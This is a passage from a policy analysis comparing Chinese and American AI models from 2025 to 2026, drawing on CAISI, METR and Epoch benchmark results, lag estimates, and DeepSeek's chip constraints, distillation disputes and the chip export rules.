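Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the study a political "hit piece". He develops open models without the usual safeguards, so he has a stake in how the government treats them, but some of his criticisms deserve an answer. He is right that outsiders cannot reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks, though keeping the questions private also prevents models from training on the answers. The largest gaps in the table above are on Cybench and CVE-Bench, which other researchers can run.

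He also complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama, but the table includes gpt-oss, which is open-weight and which V3.1 beat on six of the eight benchmarks. Hartford is right that a wider selection would have shown whether weak safeguards are common among open models or specific to DeepSeek. That matters for the security findings, but a wider selection would not change how far V3.1 was behind GPT-5.

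MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that xAI's Grok was also missing. CAISI compared DeepSeek with the best American result on each benchmark, so including Grok could only have widened the gap or left it the same.

CAISI's omission of other Chinese companies is more serious, because by August DeepSeek no longer had China's best model on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 138.5, compared with 145.3 for Alibaba's July model and 150.0 for GPT-5. If scores rise by 14 points a year, DeepSeek was about ten months behind GPT-5 and Alibaba about four. CAISI's study is good evidence about DeepSeek, but anyone who used it to judge China as a whole would have overestimated the American lead.

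The study's framing is clearly political. The administration ordered it, and the press release contrasts American AI with "adversary AI" and opens with the commerce secretary declaring that American AI "dominates". Axios reported that the results could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. None of this shows that the measurements are wrong, and METR also found DeepSeek weakest on long practical tasks. The framing mainly affected the summary, which presented mixed scores as a clear American win.

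CAISI did not convert its 2025 scores into a lag in months. It began doing so in 2026, when NIST estimated that a newer DeepSeek model was about eight months behind.

### Parity and "three to six months"

The later measurements support some of the claims that people made for R1 in January 2025 better than others:

| Claim about R1 | What later tests found |
|---|---|
| Equal to o1 in general ability | Three points lower on Epoch's index, or about three to four months behind |
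| Equal to the best American models on long tasks | At the level of September 2024, about four months behind |
| Equal to them at AI research | No better than GPT-4o, about eight months behind |
| Much cheaper to use | True in January, but GPT-5 mini was cheaper than V3.1 by late summer |

Unqualified claims of parity were therefore overstated. In general ability, Chinese models were a few months behind, a small gap compared with the two or three years commonly estimated in 2024. The gap was larger on practical work, and R1's results in competition mathematics were a poor guide to how well it could repair software, let alone carry out research.

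David Sacks's estimate of three to six months is well supported for January, when he first gave it. His remark that o1 was about four months old fits the release date of o1-preview and almost exactly matches METR's result. When he repeated the estimate in June, the lag on Epoch's index was five and a half to six and a half months, so his upper figure was about right. By December the lag was eight to nine months, so the same estimate would have been too low. Sacks was more accurate than people who spoke of parity or who had put China years behind.

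Gregory Allen compared DeepSeek's January models with the best American models of summer 2024. This fits METR's finding that V3 was about level with GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it slightly underrates R1, which METR found comparable to the best models of September 2024. Dario Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind, a little longer than the six months METR found, though his company's internal tests may have covered different abilities.

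### What officials could have known

No independent test of R1's ability to carry out long tasks existed when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January, or when he ordered the AI Action Plan three days later. After that, results arrived in time for some decisions and too late for others:

| Result | Published | Later American decisions |
|---|---|---|
| METR on V3 | February 2025 | H20 licence requirement (April) and everything after it |
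| METR on R1 | March 2025 | H20 licence requirement (April) and everything after it |
| CAISI on DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 | H200 announcement and order against state AI laws (December), H200 rule (January 2026) |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | H200 rule (January 2026) |

Epoch's comparison of US and Chinese models includes releases up to 17 December, so officials could not have seen it in that form before then. Earlier in the year, they would have had to work out the lag themselves from individual models' scores.

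METR's reports matter most for the decisions of spring and summer. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May, METR had already published its finding that R1 was at the level of the previous September's models and struggled with long tasks. That finding was also available in July, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. The government's own results, from a CAISI study ordered by a plan published that same month, came two months after the agreement. When Trump announced in December that he would allow H200 sales, his own Commerce Department had been saying for more than two months that DeepSeek was behind.

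## Whether Chinese models closed the gap after 2025

Chinese models released in 2026 are a partial test of the claims made about R1. They should have stayed close to the best American models if R1 showed that China had caught up with the United States or soon would, but the gap should have reopened if R1 owed its success to a favourable moment, as Dario Amodei argued.

Whether the gap closed after 2025 cannot settle every argument about that year. Claims of parity in January 2025 were overstated even if China caught up later, although a closing gap would make preparing for parity look wise. A steady gap would support those who described China as a close follower. A widening gap would suggest that R1 was an exception, but the alarm could also have contributed to it if companies and officials worked harder to stay ahead.

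Most independent estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, much as in 2025. On some rankings, however, one Chinese model was only weeks behind.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains:

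| Benchmark (score in %) | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
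| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three (CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), which DeepSeek had not included in its own report.

The mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models from the best ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored at least 90% on every mathematics test but only 32% on CTF-Archive and 41% on PortBench, which is almost the same pattern as V4 Pro's. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro for the kinds of test it planned to publish, but easy mathematics tests seem a simpler explanation for the pattern.

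To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the results. A model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, through the same formula used to explain the narrow MMLU-Pro gap between R1 and GPT-5.

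CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

How much this matters depends on how hard V4 Pro finds the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
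|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

To estimate the lag, CAISI fitted this model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and drew a trend line through each country's best models. The American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### How far to trust CAISI's figure

Outsiders cannot repeat the results that count most against V4 Pro. PortBench is private, and only a few organisations have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. CTF-Archive is public, but CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a sample of the tasks. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to lead.

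As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. It also controlled the software around the models and the number of tokens they could use. It published one finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them. In 2025, it had found DeepSeek's V3.1 more expensive than a similar American model.

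These precautions rule out picking the tests to suit the results, but they don't establish that the five domains were the right ones or deserved equal weight. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total although it had only one of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro did badly on that benchmark.

In its next major test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI found the Chinese model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, and on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro. So part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from the change of tests. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability lay between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

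Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggest that the gap narrowed in computer security. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The company claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranked K3 first for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). They also ranked it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text, according to Axios' *China's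 open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world on its index, which combines many benchmarks.

The reaction to Kimi K3 resembled the reaction to R1. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). He titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

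By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Its third place in July was accurate for the models on sale that week, but it did not show how K3 would compare with the models American companies were about to release.

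A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026). On average, the American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

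In a second exercise, the models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

These results cover only one kind of ability, and the testers called them preliminary. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same performance from those models. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 was therefore far below the newest American models but slightly below one three months older, so the 44-point gap does not mean it was years behind. The comparison is imperfect, since GLM-5.2 scored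 21.4% in the first report and 24.4% in the second.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar results from outside government. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of exercises. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at coding. If Moonshot trained K3 on American models' answers, those answers would have included plenty of ordinary code but fewer attacks, because the models' public versions have safeguards against hacking requests.

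### Evidence that the gap nearly closed

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure is based on Arena ratings from March, when Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. But a percentage of an Arena rating means very little, because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same and the gap would shrink to 1.6%. With a 39-point lead, voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. So voters rated the two models closely, but the 2.7% cannot be compared with the 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points by which Chinese models had trailed on other benchmarks in 2023.

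In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed by 3% on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of test questions. The gap had been 15% early in the year and 9% in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, Mint reported. This is better evidence than the Arena percentage, because LiveBench marks answers right or wrong and the gap shrank on the same benchmark over several months. However, V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth, so several models apparently fell within those 2.3 points. LiveBench may therefore no longer separate the leaders well. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

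Chinese models did best on everyday work at a low price. Bloomberg Businessweek and Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked seven models to build an online shop for an imaginary coffee business, as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes. Most of the sites worked fully, but the costs differed:

| Model | Company | Cost of building the site |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |
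| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $11.91 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |

For a job like this, a business had little reason to pay for Fable 5. It could also have chosen OpenAI's cheap model, so the test does not show that China led on price. Ben Cera, founder of the American start-up Polsia, cut the company's monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of the work to a Chinese model. He told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. So a Chinese model can be good enough for many customers and still be months behind on the hardest tasks.

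### Why the estimates in months differ

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Epoch compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month average may not mean the gap is smaller than CAISI's eight-month figure.

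As with R1, much of the disagreement is about which American model to measure the lag from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025 and was the last American record-holder that K2.6 beat. It is five months if measured from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November and was the first clearly better American model. CAISI also matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, so its estimate and Epoch's may describe gaps of similar size.

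The choice of index matters even more. A blogger who writes as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's lag on two of them:

| Index | From the nearest American models | From long-run trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model works as an agent, and K3 was strong at both. Epoch's index adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty and includes research-level mathematics, where K3 was still behind an American model seven months older. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as a measure of general ability. K3's score on Epoch's index was a preliminary calculation from the few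 results available, so the figures in the second row could be off by a month or more.

Moonshot's own choice of tests was even narrower. It published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested hacking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

These lags are all backward-looking, but scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026. It put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's index and projected that, on current trends, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic. An official who wants to know how soon China will have today's most powerful American AI needs this longer figure, though as a forecast it is less certain.

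### Estimates from late 2026

By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between them. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, and these changes account for some of their fall since July.

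Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection of how long the lag might become if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months, and says that people who thought in early 2025 that China had caught up "were only half right".

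These figures are close to the seven-month average that Epoch has measured since 2023. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a guess of two months to that average, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind without distillation. IFP calculated how far ahead American companies should be given their greater computing power, then judged from limited evidence that distillation had closed about half of that gap. If that is roughly right, even a steady lag of six or seven months doesn't show that China could have kept pace without distillation.

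The record of 2026 therefore gives little support to the view that R1 showed China had drawn level. Amodei, who expected the overlap of early 2025 to end, was only partly right, because K3 briefly repeated it on some rankings 18 months later. David Sacks's main point, that China was months behind, not years, has proved the most accurate. His original range of three to six months was slightly too short for late 2026, but 80,000 Hours also quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead".

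## DeepSeek's shortage of chips and what it shows about parity

R1 came close to o1 in January 2025, but that did not mean DeepSeek could match later models. American companies release a stronger model every few months, and each usually takes more computing power than the last. To keep up, DeepSeek planned to launch R2, a successor to R1, in May 2025, but R2 did not appear that year.

### The failed attempt to train R2

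In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2 on Ascend chips, which are made by the Chinese company Huawei. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* gives the order of events. After R1's release in January, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Ascend. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2 and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help on site. DeepSeek missed its May launch and went back to Nvidia chips for training, though it kept Ascend for inference.

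The story rests on three unnamed Financial Times sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*. Neither article includes comment from DeepSeek or Huawei, and they don't confirm each other because both rely on the same sources.

Reports also disagree about when the official encouragement came. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), which credits the three sources to Reuters, places it after Washington stopped exports of the H20 in April. That would have left DeepSeek only a few weeks to try the new chips before May, too little time for them to be the main reason it missed the launch. The January date fits the rest of the story better. SiliconANGLE also reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told employees he was disappointed with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it, so chips may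 explain only part of the delay.

DeepSeek's later releases are broadly consistent with the story. The Financial Times said R2 might arrive within weeks, but DeepSeek instead released V3.1, which had a built-in reasoning mode. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek trained V3.1 with an 8-bit number format that the company said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did not directly support such formats, so DeepSeek was preparing for future Chinese chips while it trained on American ones.

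Another detail, from DeepSeek's December technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), fits less well. The report bases its estimate of running costs on "the actual service deployed on H800 GPUs", so at least some of DeepSeek's inference was still running on Nvidia chips.

### Why training is harder on chips than inference

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At each step, every chip does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others, and the next step cannot start until the exchange is complete. Slow connections leave chips waiting, and a single faulty chip can halt the run and force engineers to restart from the last saved copy. For inference, a company can run many separate copies of the finished model on smaller groups of chips, so if one group fails, the others keep running.

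Some rough arithmetic shows why stability matters so much. Suppose that each chip fails once every five years, or 43,800 hours. Among 2,048 chips, one will fail about every

43,800 / 2,048 ≈ 21 hours

A training run as long as V3's would then stop about 64 times. If the chips failed five times as often, it would stop more than 300 times, or about once every four hours.

Software is a further difficulty. Each type of calculation in a model needs a small program, called a kernel, written to suit the chip. Training needs extra kernels to work out how to adjust the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't involve. Developers have spent years writing kernels for Nvidia's CUDA software, and far fewer have written them for CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

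Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured these problems in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), when they gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro further training on the Ascend 910C. In their initial tests, communication between chips took up 52.2% of the working time. About a quarter of the rest went to DeepSeek's unusual method of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. During attention, the chips' arithmetic units were largely idle while data moved in and out of memory, but during ordinary multiplication the main arithmetic units were busy more than 90% of the time.

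By reorganising the work and rewriting kernels, the engineers raised the share of the Ascend chips' theoretical capacity that they put to use from 11.67% to 34.22%. Much of Ascend's weakness therefore lay in software that engineers could improve, since the same chips now did almost three times as much work.

This was much easier than training R2 or V4 from scratch, because the institute's team only adapted a finished model to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports a similar claim by the Shenzhen government that 1,000 Ascend chips had handled this kind of post-training. In June 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek had hoped to launch R2, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had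 succeeded at inference but were still struggling with training.

### What DeepSeek has said about its computing power

In July 2024, before R1 existed, Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* says that "the performance gap between closed-source and open-source models appears to be widening", partly because of "insufficient computational investment" in the later stages of training open models. The paper also says that V3.2 knew less about the world than the best American models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. DeepSeek planned to use more computing power next time.

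In the same report, DeepSeek claims parity for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version allowed to reason at greater length. The table gives DeepSeek's own results, with the average number of tokens each model wrote per question in brackets. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 95.0% (15,000) |
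| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2,386 (42,000) | 2,701 (77,000) | 2,708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 37.7% (15,000) |

Speciale matched Gemini on mathematics and programming, but on Codeforces it generated three and a half times as many tokens. On the other two tests it generated about twice as many and still scored lower. Extra tokens use computing power every time someone runs the model, so DeepSeek limited them in the official V3.2, which scored lower than Speciale on every test in the table. A company short of chips can sometimes reach parity in benchmark scores by having its model generate more tokens, but it will struggle to offer the same performance to millions of users.

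DeepSeek did use more computing power for V4. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for V3, that is

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

or about three times V3's total. DeepSeek also made the model more economical. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when V4 Pro handles a text of a million tokens, it needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2. On reasoning tests, the company still put V4 Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI found in its broader tests.

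DeepSeek had little to gain by publishing its weaknesses, so these statements are fairly good evidence. However, a lack of computing power is also easier for DeepSeek to admit than weaker research. The V3.2 report doesn't explain why DeepSeek had less computing power, and only Liang, in his earlier remark, directly cited the chip bans.

### How much less China spent

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, blames the shortage on both export controls and a lack of money. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Microsoft's figure is more than four times Alibaba's average of roughly $18 billion a year, but it is also a plan, since Chan's source is an announcement from January 2025. Chan adds that four American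 companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

Alibaba is also one of the richest companies in Chinese AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 2% of Microsoft's figure for one year. Chinese start-ups would therefore have had far less computing power than the American giants even if Washington had never restricted chips. The controls made the shortage worse because even Chinese companies with enough money could not legally import the best chips.

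### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips. In October 2023, the United States had barred exports of these chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, but it had not clearly barred other companies from buying them and selling computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier government advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

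Moonshot AI depended on this arrangement. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. K3, which briefly came within weeks of the American frontier on some rankings, was therefore built largely with American hardware. Its rankings were evidence of Moonshot's skill, but not of China's ability to compete without American chips.

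### Distillation and the companies' denials

Distillation reduces the computing power a company needs to train a model. R1 learned by trial and error, but a company with good worked answers from a stronger American model can train on them directly and skip many of the failed attempts.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times.

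The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges helped. But some evidence comes from Chinese sources. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers.

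For both V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into one general model. The word "distillation" in a technical report is therefore not an admission of the practice American companies object to, which is the unauthorised use of their own models.

Two rough estimates imply that distillation saves Chinese companies several months. SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a Korean article, relays an estimate from inside DeepSeek that its lag would grow from 3–6 months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. The Institute for Progress estimates a 13-month lag without distillation. But Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that published Chinese research also shows genuine innovation.

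### The rental rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to close the rental route (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a government measure of chip power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s.

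DeepSeek trained V3 on almost three times that many H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. A Chinese company would now need a licensed supplier to rent enough computing power in one place to repeat V3's training in two months.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and Reuters reported a week later that Chinese companies were falling behind schedule. Z.ai had planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, that month. An unnamed source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027, but attributed the existing delay partly to better American defences against distillation. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot have caused much of that delay.

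Moonshot's delay is also a forecast. The company released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Another unnamed source said Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That would put K4 around the middle of 2027. The same source said capacity inside China could not make up the difference.

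Moonshot has other options. Reuters' sources said it was looking for computing power in Europe, planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, and had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers also have 90 days to obtain licences.

### DeepSeek's return to Ascend

DeepSeek kept working with Huawei after R2. In September 2026, AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, worth about $2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Hess (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that DeepSeek was also influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.

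DeepSeek has published software for Ascend chips that imitates its own Nvidia versions, so programmers can switch with fewer changes. But TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* notes that much of it requires the newest Ascend chips, which few people have, and that DeepSeek ran its tests on hardware that was not publicly available.

DeepSeek now plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main chip for training V5 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). V5 would be the company's first major model to do its initial training on Ascend, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026).

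Tom's Hardware compares the 950DT with Nvidia's newest chip. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 35 to 50 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB a second | 19 to 22 TB a second |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2 TB a second | 2.6 TB a second |

Huawei has nearly caught up on the speed of its links, one of the weaknesses that the Financial Times' sources named. It is furthest behind on arithmetic. On these figures, the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's reported order could together do about as much arithmetic as 9,000 Rubin chips.

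### Fragile parity or a temporary cost

Supporters of export controls can argue that the shortage shows how fragile R1's success was. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to match an American model, failed when it tried Huawei's, and then admitted it lacked computing power. Moonshot stayed closer to the frontier by renting chips it could not import.

DeepSeek's statements in the V3.2 report and Moonshot's reported dependence on foreign data centres are better evidence than R2 that a lack of chips held Chinese companies back. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried Ascend chips because Chinese officials encouraged it to, and it still had Nvidia chips to go back to. R2's failed training runs therefore show the difficulty of switching to Chinese chips before they were ready.

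On the opposite reading, the shortage is a temporary difficulty in building a Chinese chip industry, and American controls have sped up that work. The Business Times' *DeepSeek and Huawei take aim at Nvidia's formidable moat* argues that the controls have intensified the chip race. Chan's figures support this. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. In the Financial Times' article on R2, the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta attributed Huawei's troubles to "growing pains" and expected the company to catch up eventually.

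But Chinese factories still cannot make enough advanced chips. The controls deny them the best chipmaking machines, so they must print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Chan reports that they hope to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within a year or two (a wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips). This increase is only a target, and V5 is the same kind of plan as R2.

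Chan accepts part of both arguments. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. Which effect matters more depends largely on when the most powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a delay now helps the United States a great deal, but if it takes 15 years, China may by then have built up its chip industry in response to the controls.

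On both readings, China was nowhere near parity in chips in 2025. Chinese companies later stayed within months of the frontier, but partly by using American chips and, if the accusations are right, the answers of American models. An official who concluded from R1 that China could already keep up without American technology was therefore mistaken, even if Huawei eventually makes that possible.

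## Whether parity claims changed chip export controls

Between April and December 2025, the Trump administration made five major decisions about AI chip exports. The first tightened the controls on China, and the later ones mostly loosened them. If officials loosened the controls because they believed China had caught up, their statements at the time should show some trace of that belief. They also had other motives. Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back, China controlled metals that American factories needed, and the government found that it could charge for permission to export.

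### Five decisions and the reasons officials gave

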